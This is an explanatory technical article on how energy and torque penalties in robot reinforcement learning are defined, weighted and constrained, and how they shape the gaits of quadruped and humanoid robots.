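# Energy and torque penalties in robot learning and the behavior they produce

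## How robots learn to move, and why effort is charged

Energy and torque penalties lower a robot's training score according to how hard its motors work. Engineers use them widely when training robots by trial and error, especially robots with legs. Another part of the score rewards the task, such as walking at a commanded speed. A penalty can turn frantic foot tapping into a recognizable walk, but it can also leave a robot crawling when it should run.

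In *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) describe training entirely in simulation as a widely used way to build walking controllers. The method has spread from four-legged robots to humanoids.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number that grades the result, and shifts toward the actions that brought higher numbers. For example, in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) used this method to train Unitree's A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kilograms, to walk forward at a set speed.

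The A1's control program reads the robot's state a hundred times a second. The state here is thirty numbers: the angle and speed of each of twelve joints, the roll and pitch of the trunk, and four on-off signals for whether each foot touches the ground. From the state and its own previous output, the program computes an action, which is a target angle for each joint. The rule for choosing an action from the state is called the policy. In the A1, the policy is a small neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it.

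After each action the simulator returns a reward, a single number for that hundredth of a second. The quantity that training maximizes is the discounted return, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many attempts, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which Fu and colleagues set to 0.998. At that value, a point earned five seconds from now counts for about 37 percent of a point earned now, and one earned ten seconds from now for about 14 percent. An action that is penalized now can still increase the sum if it prevents a fall three seconds later.

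Each attempt is called an episode. For the A1, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or ten seconds. It ends early if the trunk sinks below 0.28 meters, rolls by more than 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) or pitches by more than 0.2 radians. Ending early saves computing time on hopeless attempts, but it also affects what the robot learns. Without the height limit, the effort penalty could lead the robot to learn to lie down, because lying down uses almost no energy.

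The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, collects a batch of 100,000 steps, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how much each update can change the policy. Fu and colleagues repeated this 15,000 times, for a total of 1.5 billion steps. This is equivalent to about 174 days of continuous walking and took about 24 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

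### From a target angle to a moving leg

A target angle does not move anything by itself. Between the policy and the motor sits a proportional-derivative controller, a short formula that turns the target into torque, the twisting force at the joint:

$$\tau = K_p(\hat{q} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

The joint's current angle is $q$, its target is $\hat{q}$, and its speed is $\dot{q}$. The first part of the formula acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward the target, and the second acts like a damper that resists motion. On the physical A1, the two gains are $K_p = 55$ and $K_d = 0.8$. If a knee is at rest 0.2 radians short of its target, the formula gives 55 × 0.2 = 11 newton-meters, roughly the torque on a person's elbow when they hold a 3.5-kilogram weight with the forearm level. If the knee is already swinging toward the target at 5 radians per second, the damper subtracts 0.8 × 5 = 4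 newton-meters, leaving 7.

In their review, *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) stress that the leg never reaches the angle the spring pulls it toward during the motion, so the target angle in effect specifies a force. A policy can also output torque directly, but it then has to make about 1,000 decisions a second, while 50 are enough for target angles. Target angles also make early learning easier, because even random targets near the standing pose tend to keep the legs under the body.

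The simulator advances in steps of 0.0025 seconds, four for each decision by the A1's policy. At each step, it calculates how the torques, gravity and the forces at the feet accelerate every part of the body, then moves the robot to its position at the end of the step.

Torque alone is a poor measure of energy. Joint power, in watts, is torque times joint speed, so the swinging knee above delivers 7 × 5 = 35 watts. Energy is power added up over time, so 35 watts for one second is 35 joules, enough to lift a liter of water about three and a half meters. A knee that bears weight without turning has torque but zero joint power, although its motor still draws current and warms up.

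In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) recorded the electrical power of a Unitree Go2, a 16-kilogram relative of the A1. Its electronics draw 44 watts before any leg moves. Walking at one meter per second with five kilograms on its back, the robot drew 244 watts under one learned policy and 142 under another. Without the 44 watts that no gait can change, the second policy used about half the power of the first, which suggests how much an energy penalty could save.

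### Why the training happens in simulation

Few people could put a real robot through 174 days of falls. Ha and colleagues point out that hardware data is expensive, that legged robots fall easily, and that there is no reliable way to set them upright for the next attempt. A simulator resets easily and can run many copies of a robot at once. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained 8,192 simulated robots in parallel for a later experiment on the A1, described in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*.

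Running the finished policy on a physical robot is called sim-to-real transfer, and it often fails. Real motors behave differently once they are warm, signals arrive late, and rubber feet deform, while most simulators assume rigid contact. Trial and error is also very good at finding movements that score well in the simulator, including some that work only because the simulated physics is wrong.

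The usual remedy is domain randomization, in which engineers vary the simulated physics during training so that the policy can't exploit any single version of it. For ordinary ground, Fu and colleagues drew the friction coefficient from between 0.6 and 1.2, added up to half a kilogram of load, and let the motors be up to 5 percent stronger or weaker than specified. For rough terrain, they widened the friction range to between 0.05 and 4.5 and raised the maximum load to six kilograms. Engineers hope that the real robot will fall somewhere within the range the policy has learned to handle. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026), a project on humanoid walking, varies joint properties such as maximum torque and friction much more widely, by 50 percent in either direction, instead of modeling the real motors.

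However, as Frey and colleagues note, a policy that must suit every version of the robot is an average solution rather than the best one for the robot at hand. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) instead fitted the simulator to each robot. They hung the robot in the air, drove its joints back and forth at rising frequencies, and searched for the friction, damping, inertia and delay that made the simulated legs match the recorded motion. They then trained with those values, without randomizing the robot's own dynamics, and used only four reward terms, one of them a physical estimate of energy loss. On the four-legged ANYmal, the energy used per unit of weight and distance was 32 percent lower than with earlier methods. The motor model and the reward changed together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The two are linked, though, because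 the simulator also computes the effort penalty, so an error in the motor model makes the penalty wrong too.

The policies transferred fairly well from simulation to the real A1 without retraining on the hardware. An additional network estimated properties such as load and friction from the robot's recent movements. Over three trials per speed, the robot averaged 0.396 meters per second for a target of 0.375, 0.914 for a target of 0.9, and 1.714 for a target of 1.5, which was 14 percent above the target.

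### The penalized reward

Most designs that charge for effort share one form:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, c$$

The robot receives the task reward $r_{\text{task}}$ for doing its job. The effort term $c$ measures the torque, power or energy used in that step, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The choice of which quantity to penalize has its own consequences. Some designs replace the weighted sum with an energy cap, which is a fixed limit on effort, or a success floor, which is a fixed minimum for task performance.

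For the A1, the task reward is a bonus for staying upright, equal to 20 times the target speed, minus 20 times the error in forward speed, minus small penalties for drifting sideways and turning. The effort penalty is the joint power summed over the twelve motors, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ of 0.04. A speed error of 0.1 meters per second lowers the reward by two points, as do 50 watts of joint power. A change of gait that makes the robot 0.1 meters per second too slow therefore still raises the total reward if it saves more than 50 watts.

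At a target speed of 0.9 meters per second, the bonus is 18 points per step. A robot that stands still loses all 18 to the speed error and scores zero. A robot that walks at the target speed scores 18 minus 0.04 times its power in watts, so walking beats standing as long as it uses less than 450 watts. Around the 500th round of training updates, Fu and colleagues saw the robot stand still and use almost no energy. Later it began to walk, using slightly more energy.

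A penalty weight can only be interpreted together with its formula. *GS-Playground* (2026), a paper on a robot simulator, uses a weight of 0.00001 for both a Go2 and a humanoid. That weight multiplies squared torque, so comparing it with the A1's weight doesn't show which robots are penalized more for effort.

Designers give several reasons for the second term, some better supported than others. The clearest reason is battery life. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry et al., 2025) reports that a Go2 typically runs for one to four hours on a charge at low speed and then needs one to two hours to recharge.

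Walking robots often stop because a motor overheats before the battery runs out. With the policy that drew 244 watts, the Go2 shut down after 19 minutes because a motor had overheated, while with the 142-watt policy it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty. Qian and colleagues found the same problem on the A1 with a three-kilogram load. A front knee overheated after about 7 minutes, and a reward that accounted for motor temperature extended the walk to about 27 minutes. An ordinary effort penalty only partly solves the problem, since the Go2 policy that failed after 19 minutes was trained with a penalty on joint power. A penalty on torque works better; in simulations by Ségas and colleagues with a five-kilogram load, adding a penalty on squared torque lowered the temperature the hottest motor was heading toward from 131 to 80 degrees Celsius, just below the shutdown point of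 about 86.

The strongest reasons for penalizing effort are smooth motion and transfer to hardware. Simulated motors can reverse direction at any moment without wearing out, so a reward for speed alone does not favor a smooth stride over vibration. Ha and colleagues describe a standard simulated humanoid that, when rewarded for moving forward, often glides along on joints that oscillate at high frequency, which no real machine could do. Fu and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty by removing the energy term from the A1's reward. Every policy they then trained made the robot tap its feet rapidly against the ground, and under one policy it fell off the simulated terrain after four seconds. They judged that such movements could burn out the real motors and would not transfer to the robot. With the energy term in place, torque, joint speed and foot slip all fell during training, although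 the reward had no terms for them.

Safety is the least supported reason for penalizing effort. Peri and colleagues argue that high-energy behavior wears out actuators and can destabilize a robot's contact with the ground, and they give one example. A Go2 policy trained with $\lambda = 0$ could not complete a walk of 12 feet (3.7 meters) and made such large jumps that the researchers excluded it from the comparison, whereas policies trained to save torque completed the walk. This example covers only one robot on one task, and jumping less does not by itself make a robot safe to stand next to.

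Two questions about the term remain open. The first is what behavior it produces, since movement that takes little effort is not necessarily good. In the same work by Peri and colleagues, a simulated dog crawled instead of running once $\lambda$ reached 0.1, and a policy for the Go2 moved two legs and dragged the others. The second is whether the term limits what a robot, or any agent built to reach a goal, will do. As written, it penalizes effort without capping it, so a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of force.

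## What the penalty measures and what the battery pays

The effort term $c$ in the penalized reward has no standard definition. Some designers add up torques, others add up joint power, and a few estimate the electrical power that the motors draw. One formula can heavily penalize a movement that another doesn't penalize at all, so the choice affects what the robot learns. The value of $c$ can also differ a good deal from the energy that leaves the battery.

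### Torque, power and heat

The simplest formulas use only the torque $\tau_j$ at each joint $j$:

$$c = \sum_j |\tau_j| \qquad \text{or} \qquad c = \sum_j \tau_j^2$$

Peri and colleagues penalize the sum of absolute torques, so each newton-meter adds the same amount to the penalty, whichever way the motor pushes. Squaring the torques instead penalizes concentrated effort more heavily. With squaring, 20 newton-meters at one joint adds 400 to the penalty, while 10 at each of two joints adds 200 in total. Neither formula includes speed. In one of Peri and colleagues' training runs, which had no constraint on body height, the policy reduced torque by raising the robot's body as high as it could. That left the joints little room to move, so the robot kept up with the commanded speed by taking short, rapid steps.

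Papers sometimes report a sum of torques as energy, though it isn't one. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) compares the "energy consumption" of different policies by recording squared torques over 100 meters in simulation and 5 meters on the real robot. *Comparative Study on Agility, Efficiency, and Impact Absorption of Bipedal Robots* (2026) criticizes rewards that simplify energy use in this way.

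Other designers use joint power, $\tau_j \dot q_j$, which is positive when the motor drives the joint and negative when it brakes it. There are three common ways of adding it up:

$$c_{\text{signed}} = \sum_j \tau_j \dot q_j \qquad c_{\text{absolute}} = \sum_j |\tau_j \dot q_j| \qquad c_{\text{positive}} = \sum_j \max(\tau_j \dot q_j,\, 0)$$

Fu and colleagues used the signed sum for the A1. They note that the robot's actual consumption depends on details of its hardware and that they could not measure it directly. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training humanoids to walk within an energy limit, uses the absolute sum. It leaves out friction and heat because both are hard to quantify. The positive-only sum counts driving and ignores braking. *Sim-to-Real* (2018), which works with a small four-legged robot called Minitaur, adds the signed powers of all joints and then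 takes the absolute value of the total. Braking at one joint can then offset driving at another, but the robot is never rewarded for braking overall.

All four versions omit heat. An electric motor produces torque by passing current through copper windings, and the resistance of the copper turns part of the power into heat (Joule heating). The motor's torque is its current $i$ times a constant $k$, and a gearbox with ratio $r$ multiplies that torque at the joint. A joint torque $\tau$ therefore needs a current of $\tau/(rk)$, and windings with resistance $R$ heat up at the rate

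$$P_{\text{heat}} = R\,i^2 = \frac{R}{r^2 k^2}\,\tau^2$$

Adding this to the joint power gives an estimate of the electrical power that the motors need:

$$P_{\text{el}} = \sum_j \left( \tau_j \dot q_j + \frac{R_j}{r_j^2 k_j^2}\,\tau_j^2 \right)$$

Squared torque measures a physical quantity as long as each joint has its own coefficient. This is why a squared-torque penalty suits the problem of overheating motors, as in Ségas and colleagues' simulations of the Go2. The electrical estimate still leaves out magnetic losses in the motors' iron, losses in the drive electronics, and the power that computers and sensors use.

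### Two worked examples

Bjelonic and colleagues publish the motor data of Tytan, a four-legged robot of about 52 kilograms built at ETH Zurich. Each hip motor has a constant of 0.59 newton-meters per ampere, a resistance of 1.04 ohms and a gear ratio of 5.6. If one hip holds 20 newton-meters without moving, its joint power is zero, so any penalty based on joint power alone is also zero. The motor still carries about 6 amperes and produces about 38 watts of heat.

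A robot standing still on bent legs uses battery power to hold torque at several joints at once. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that standing on straighter legs takes less power. A penalty on mechanical joint power alone doesn't favor straighter legs in a motionless robot, because that power is zero when the joints are still.

Now suppose that two hips each exert 10 newton-meters at 5 radians per second, one driving its joint at +50 watts and the other braking at −50 watts. The formulas give very different costs:

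| Formula | One joint holding 20 N·m | Two joints at +50 W and −50 W |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute torques | 20 N·m | 20 N·m |
| Sum of squared torques | 400 (N·m)² | 200 (N·m)² |
| Signed joint power | 0 W | 0 W |
| Absolute joint power | 0 W | 100 W |
| Positive power only | 0 W | 50 W |
| Signed joint power plus heat | 38 W | 19 W |

How much power the battery supplies to the pair depends on where the braking power goes. A motor that brakes a leg works as a generator. If the electronics can pass its current to the motor that is driving, the battery supplies only the power lost as heat, about 19 watts. If they can't, the driving motor draws its full 60 watts from the battery and the robot wastes the braking power. The absolute sum of 100 watts matches neither case because it counts braking and driving equally, although braking draws less from the battery.

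Seok, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Design Principles for Energy-Efficient Legged Locomotion and Implementation on the MIT Cheetah*, measured energy recovery on a 33-kilogram robot whose electronics they had designed to recover braking energy. They dropped the Cheetah onto one leg, which the motors made behave like a damped spring. The batteries recovered 63 percent of the braking work, and most of the rest heated the motor windings. When the robot ran at 6 meters per second, its total power briefly fell to zero but never below. Power from the braking legs went to the driving legs, and almost none returned to the batteries.

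Adding joint powers with their signs is therefore reasonable for a robot with such electronics, provided that the formula also includes heat. *Comparative Study* uses such a formula. Bjelonic and colleagues add a correction for moments when the whole robot brakes more than it drives. They count a positive total in full and multiply a negative one by a recovery factor, which is 0.3 for Tytan and 0 for ANYmal. A total of −50 watts therefore counts as −15 watts for Tytan and 0 for ANYmal.

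### The energy balance of a stride

Why the signs matter so much becomes clear over a full stride. Let $E$ be the robot's mechanical energy, meaning the energy of its motion plus the energy of its height. The motors change $E$ at the rate of the signed joint power. Foot impacts, sliding feet and damping in the joints remove energy at some rate $P_{\text{loss}}$:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \sum_j \tau_j \dot q_j - P_{\text{loss}}$$

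In steady walking on level ground, the robot ends each stride at the same height, in the same posture and at the same speed as it began, so $E$ has not changed. Adding up both sides over a stride of duration $T$ gives

$$\int_0^T \sum_j \tau_j \dot q_j \, dt = \int_0^T P_{\text{loss}} \, dt = L$$

where $L$ is the total mechanical loss. Seok and colleagues make the same point when they describe locomotion as a purely dissipative process. A crane ends its work with a load higher up, but a robot that has crossed a level floor has turned all the energy it used into heat.

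Let $W^+$ be the driving work in one stride and $W^-$ the braking work, both written as positive numbers. The balance says that $W^+ - W^- = L$, so the three power formulas give

$$\text{signed} = L \qquad \text{positive only} = L + W^- \qquad \text{absolute} = L + 2W^-$$

If the motors drive with 100 joules and brake with 60, the three formulas give 40, 100 and 160 joules. The first subtracts the braking work, the second ignores it and the third adds it. The first, signed formula treats braking as if each joule returned to the battery and came out again without loss. Under it, a robot could swing a leg forward hard and stop it again with almost no penalty, as long as impacts and damping stayed small.

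One advantage of the signed formula is that $L$ consists of losses designers want to reduce anyway. This may explain why foot slip fell during the A1's training. The balance does not directly explain the fall in torque that Fu and colleagues also saw.

The result changes on a slope. A 12-kilogram robot that descends at 0.1 meters per second loses potential energy at a rate of about 12 watts, and any of this power that the motors absorb by braking counts as negative in the penalty. If the motors absorb enough, the signed penalty becomes a bonus. The derivation also assumes that the simulator conserves energy, which may not hold when there are numerical errors.

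On real hardware, $L$ can be a small part of the energy the battery supplies. Seok and colleagues calculated from the currents in the Cheetah's motors that it used 973 watts at 6 meters per second. Heating the windings took 739 watts, and the other 234 watts were net mechanical work, which the robot lost in its gears, its joints and its contact with the ground. The signed formula would count only the 234 watts, or 24 percent. For two other walking robots, Cornell Ranger and ATRIAS, they cite mechanical shares of 21 percent and 24 to 40 percent. On machines like these, a change of gait that saves 20 watts of mechanical work but adds 50 watts of heat lowers the signed penalty and drains the battery faster.

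### Torque as a stand-in for battery current

Peri and colleagues chose absolute torque because they wanted to reduce the current drawn from the battery rather than the energy used by the whole system, and their simulator did not provide current. They argue that motor current is proportional to torque and that the absolute value captures it in both directions. Joint power would underestimate the current whenever a joint pushes hard while barely moving, as the motionless hip does.

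Absolute torque is proportional to the current in the motor, but not to the current from the battery. The electronics between the two change the voltage, so a motor can carry a large current at low voltage while the battery supplies a small one at high voltage. At 20 newton-meters, Tytan's motionless hip carries 6 amperes but needs only 38 watts, which is 0.8 amperes from a 48-volt battery. At 40 newton-meters, the motor current doubles, while the battery current quadruples to about 3.2 amperes. If the hip delivers 20 newton-meters while turning at 5 radians per second, it needs 138 watts, or 2.9 amperes from the battery, more than three times what it draws at the same torque when motionless. Absolute torque therefore understates the battery current needed for high torques and omits the additional current needed for movement.

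Peri and colleagues also acknowledge that a plain sum ignores differences between motors and gear ratios, and they suggest adding coefficients where these are known. Tytan's knee is an extreme case because its lever mechanism has a gear ratio that varies between 0.8 and 9. Holding 20 newton-meters there takes about 5 watts at the highest ratio and 684 watts at the lowest, so no single coefficient would be right for that joint.

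Torque is only a rough proxy for battery use, but it can still be useful. In Peri and colleagues' tests on the Go2, policies that applied less torque also tended to draw less current from the battery.

### Comparing a formula with measured power

In *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, Nai, You and colleagues (2025) compared a standard formula with the measured battery current of a Unitree Go1, another small four-legged robot. They started with a policy that could already walk and retrained it separately with two penalties. The first penalty was joint power plus winding heat, with each motor's total set to zero if it was negative. This formula gives 60 watts for the two hips in the example. The second penalty used a power model learned from the robot itself.

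To build that model, the team recorded the battery current while the Go1 walked and trained a neural network to predict it from the motors' torques and speeds. The battery's voltage stayed stable during a run, so they could use current as a proxy for power. They then added the network to the simulator and penalized the current it predicted.

A model like this is reliable only for movements similar to those in its data, and training will exploit its errors elsewhere. Nai and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy in each round. After retraining, they tested the six most promising policies on the robot, added the new recordings to the data and fitted the model again. They ran this cycle four times. For the standard formula, they tried 30 combinations of settings and tested the 24 policies that scored best by that formula, so both methods had the same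 number of robot trials.

In each test, the original and retrained policies took turns on the same robot, switching every 80 seconds. The team counted only one-second segments in which the robot's speed was within 10 percent of the command, so a policy could not appear efficient by walking too slowly. Savings are relative to the original policy. The net figures exclude the power the robot uses while its motors are idle, which the gross figures include.

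| Speed | Standard formula, net (gross) | Learned model, net (gross) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 11.8% (8.3%) | 28.4% (19.6%) |
| 0.8 m/s | 6.2% (4.5%) | 27.0% (20.3%) |
| 1.1 m/s | 5.0% (3.9%) | 24.2% (19.4%) |

The learned model saved more than twice as much at the lowest speed and more than four times as much at the other two. With it, the robot's torques became smoother and smaller at important joints, and its front legs moved from a splayed stance to one closer to the body. The idle electronics' share of the total power can be calculated from the net and gross savings. If that share is $s$, the gross saving equals the net saving times $1 - s$. For the learned model, $s$ is about 31 percent at 0.5 meters per second, 25 percent at 0.8 and 20 percent at 1.1.

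More worryingly, predicted and measured savings were negatively correlated among the policies trained with the formula, and many policies predicted to save power used more. On this robot, the formula was therefore a poor guide for fine-tuning a policy that already walks well. It might still distinguish a calm walk from frantic tapping, which these results don't rule out because Nai and colleagues tested only the policies that it rated best.

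The experiment does not show which part of the formula was at fault. The learned model used the same inputs, torque and speed, so a lack of other measurements can't be the whole explanation. One possible cause is the rule that sets negative totals to zero, which leaves out braking current that another motor could use. Losses in the iron and the electronics are other possible causes. The team needed 384,000 measurements, all from one robot on flat ground.

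### Cost of transport and the price of staying switched on

To compare robots of different sizes, researchers use the cost of transport, which is energy divided by weight times distance, or equally power divided by weight times speed:

$$\text{CoT} = \frac{\text{energy}}{m g\, d} = \frac{P}{m g\, v}$$

The Go2 in Ségas and colleagues' tests weighed about 206 newtons with its load. At one meter per second, its cost of transport was about 1.2 under the policy that drew 244 watts and about 0.7 under the policy that drew 142 watts. The Cheetah reached 0.5. Cost of transport is closer to a car's fuel consumption than to an efficiency, because a robot on level ground does no useful work to compare with its energy use.

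The cost of transport is awkward to use as a penalty at each step because it grows without limit as the robot slows to a stop. Bjelonic and colleagues instead divide their power estimate by one plus the square of the commanded speed, because losses grow roughly with the square of speed. This reduces the penalty to a half at a commanded speed of one meter per second and to a fifth at two meters per second.

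They also measured where the energy goes. Their robots walked around a 400-meter track on one battery charge. In separate tests, they ran down the battery with the motors switched off, and again with the robot hanging from a crane, its motor drives on but commanding no current. Subtracting these idle costs left the part due to walking:

| Part of the cost of transport | ANYmal C (older) | ANYmal D | Tytan |
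|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 1.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Motor drives at rest | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Computers and sensors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Total | 1.86 | 1.27 | 0.97 |

Locomotion uses less than half of the energy in both ANYmal D and Tytan, so even a perfect gait could not halve ANYmal D's consumption at that speed. Bjelonic and colleagues conclude that better control alone cannot make robots as efficient as animals, and they give a total of 0.48 for dogs.

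The 32 percent improvement comes from the two ANYmal columns, which compare two versions of the robot tested at different speeds and air temperatures. The older version's idle figures also appear to be copied from the newer one, so the apparent halving of locomotion losses is less certain than the drop in the total. Bjelonic and colleagues attribute the gain to straighter knees, which their motor model made possible by removing the need to randomize the robot's dynamics. Tytan's results give this explanation some support. Its knees can't straighten fully, and its locomotion cost is only about 11 percent lower than ANYmal D's, even though it has more efficient drives and lighter legs.

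Leaving idle power out of the penalty is often harmless. If the speed and the length of an episode are fixed, idle power adds the same amount to every step and can't change which gait is cheapest. It matters when the robot can choose its own speed. Suppose that the more efficient Go2 policy uses 44 watts for electronics plus 98 watts for walking at one meter per second, and that the walking part grows with the square of speed $v$. The energy per meter is then

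$$\frac{44}{v} + 98\,v$$

which is lowest at about 0.67 meters per second. Without the 44 watts, the formula becomes $98\,v$, and the cheapest way to cover a meter is to creep as slowly as possible.

### How the chosen cost changes the movement

The exact formula seems to affect the details of a gait more than its broad pattern. C. David Remy's group at the University of Michigan uses computers to search for the most economical movement without specifying any gaits in advance. Smit-Anseeuw, Gleason and colleagues minimized the electrical cost of transport for a realistic model of RAMone, a two-legged robot that moves in a plane, in *The Energetic Benefit of Robotic Gait Selection* (2017). Walking used the least energy at low speeds, and running, with a long phase in the air, used the least at higher speeds. Robohub's *Robotic gaits to save energy* (2018) describes similar results from the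 group for four-legged models, which walk, trot and gallop as speed rises. Animals change gaits in the same order, although muscles and electric motors use energy very differently.

Remy's earlier *Comparison of Cost Functions for Electrically Driven Running Robots* (2012) computed the best running motion under five different cost functions for a model of a one-legged hopper with springs between its motors and joints. The hopper ran in every case, but the motors injected energy at different times and moved by very different amounts. The best gear ratio differed by a factor of two, so the choice of cost function would also have changed the robot's design. These differences were similar across a wide range of speeds and hopping heights. Cost functions based only on force did poorly, which is a reason not to rely on torque alone.

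In that model heat did not dominate energy use, whereas in the Cheetah it made up 76 percent. The two results need not conflict, because the hopper's springs store and return energy, while the Cheetah's low gear ratio of 5.8 requires more current for the same joint torque. Seok and colleagues note that a higher ratio would reduce the heat but make the legs harder to move and increase the energy lost in impacts.

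## Setting the strength of the penalty

Designers decide how much an effort penalty counts against the task. They can give the penalty a fixed weight, raise the weight during training, set a limit on effort or on task performance, or let training reduce effort only where this doesn't hurt the task. The choice can determine whether a robot runs, walks or crawls, even if its body, task and effort formula stay the same.

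### What a fixed weight can select

In this invented example, a robot can learn only four policies. Return is the total task reward in an episode, and energy is the total effort penalty before weighting. The last three columns show return minus λ times energy for three values of the penalty weight λ.

| Policy | Return | Energy | λ = 0.5 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 900 | 100 | 850 | −100 | −1,100 |
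| Jog | 850 | 40 | 830 | 450 | 50 |
| Walk | 600 | 30 | 585 | 300 | 0 |
| Crawl | 300 | 10 | 295 | 200 | 100 |

Running earns 50 points more than jogging and uses 60 more units of energy, so it scores higher as long as λ is below 50/60, or about 0.83. Jogging scores highest from there until λ reaches about 18.3, and crawling scores highest above that. If the robot could also stand still, for no return and no energy, standing would score highest once λ exceeded 30.

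No penalty weight makes walking the highest-scoring gait for this robot. Changing from crawling to walking gains 300 points before the penalty and uses 20 more units of energy, which is 15 points per unit. Changing from walking to jogging gains 25 points per unit. Any weight low enough to make walking better than crawling therefore also makes jogging better than walking. As a designer raises the weight, the best gait switches directly from jogging to crawling.

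Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) reported a similar jump with a simulated Minitaur in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*. They rewarded forward speed without an upper limit and tried four weights for the penalty on motor power. The robot stood still with the largest weight, 0.003, and moved at about 1.25 meters per second with the other three, fast enough to reach the end of the course before time ran out. Some weight between 0.001 and 0.003 might have produced a moderate speed, but finding it would have taken more training runs.

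A weight that works for one task may fail on another. In Peri and colleagues' simulations, a weight of 0.1 made a dog crawl when it was supposed to run, but worked well when the dog only had to walk. For a humanoid that had to sit, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 worked equally well. The right weight also depends on the scale of the task rewards. If a designer doubles every task reward, the penalty weight has to double to keep the same balance.

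### Raising the weight during training

A robot trained with the full penalty from the start may learn to stand still before it has learned to walk. One way to reduce this risk is to start with a small weight and raise it. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) did this when training a Go2 to follow speed commands over stairs, slopes and rough ground. The weight on absolute joint power rose linearly over the first 12,000 rounds of training and then stayed constant.

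In simulation, the penalty lowered the mechanical cost of transport on flat ground from 1.18 to 0.28, but it also lowered the average difficulty of the terrain that the robot mastered from level 3.72 to level 3.11. This comparison tests the penalty as a whole, not the effect of increasing it gradually.

Once the weight stops rising, its final value alone determines which policy scores highest. A schedule can help training reach that policy, but it can't make walking the best choice in the example.

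### Caps, floors and the Lagrange multiplier

Instead of choosing a weight, a designer can choose a limit. Let $R(\pi)$ be the average return of a policy $\pi$ and $C(\pi)$ its average effort cost. An energy cap $b$ gives the problem

$$\max_\pi R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le b$$

and a success floor $R_{\min}$ gives

$$\min_\pi C(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi) \ge R_{\min}$$

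In the example, a cap of 30 rules out running and jogging. It selects walking, which has the higher return of the two remaining policies and which no weight could select. A floor of 800 leaves only running and jogging, and selects jogging because it uses less energy.

Limits are also easier to interpret, because designers can state them in joules or meters per second. Designers still have to find a good value. Huang and colleagues tried five caps between 20 and 100 joules before settling on 60 for their small humanoid.

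Most learning algorithms can't handle a limit directly, so designers often turn it into a penalty whose weight changes during training. For a cap, the combined objective is the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - b\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two updates. First it improves the policy as if $\lambda$ were a fixed weight. Then it compares the effort with the cap and adjusts the multiplier:

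$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - b)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the multiplier $\lambda$ changes. If the robot uses more effort than the cap allows, $\lambda$ rises, which increases the penalty on effort. If it uses less, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero.

Huang and colleagues print this update with a minus sign instead of a plus, which would weaken the energy penalty whenever the robot used too much energy. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the multiplier as rising while the robot exceeds the cap, which matches the plus sign. The error is therefore probably in the printed formula and not in their program. A minus sign would be correct for a success floor, where the multiplier has to rise when the return is too low.

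### Why the multiplier can miss the best policy

A multiplier that adjusts itself still produces a weighted sum at every moment, so it has the same gap as a fixed weight. Suppose the cap is 30 units and training always finds the best of the four policies for the current $\lambda$. The multiplier starts at zero, and the robot runs, using 70 units more than the cap. Once the multiplier rises past 0.83, the robot jogs, which is still 10 units over. The multiplier keeps rising until it passes 18.3, when the robot crawls and uses 20 units less than the cap. The multiplier then falls, and the robot jogs again.

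With small steps, this cycle goes on forever. Each round of jogging raises the multiplier half as much as a round of crawling lowers it, so the robot jogs two thirds of the time and crawls one third. The average energy is exactly 30 and the average return is about 667. But if the designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, the robot either jogs, which breaks the cap, or crawls, which earns half as much as walking.

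The gap closes if the designer lets the robot choose at random before each episode, jogging with probability 2/3 and crawling with probability 1/3. On average, this mixture meets the cap and earns 667 points, compared with 600 for walking. Mathematicians call this 67-point difference a duality gap, and it exists only when the robot must use just one of the four policies. The designer may not want a mixture, however, because two thirds of the episodes would use 40 units, which is over the cap.

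Even when mixing is allowed, the right multiplier does not determine the right mixture, because at $\lambda$ = 18.3, jogging, crawling and every mixture of the two have the same score. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this problem with the example of an agent that has to watch two regions, spending at least a third of its time in each and as much of the rest as possible in a neutral zone between them. From the neutral zone it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or go back. The best policy is to choose between the two available options with equal probability at every step, which divides the time equally among the three places.

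No weighted reward makes spending a third of the time in each region the only optimal policy. If a step in a region is worth more than a step in the neutral zone, the agent does best by staying in one region forever. If it is worth less, the agent should leave a region as soon as it arrives, so it spends half its time in the neutral zone and can't spend a third of it in each region. If all steps are worth the same, every policy is equally good.

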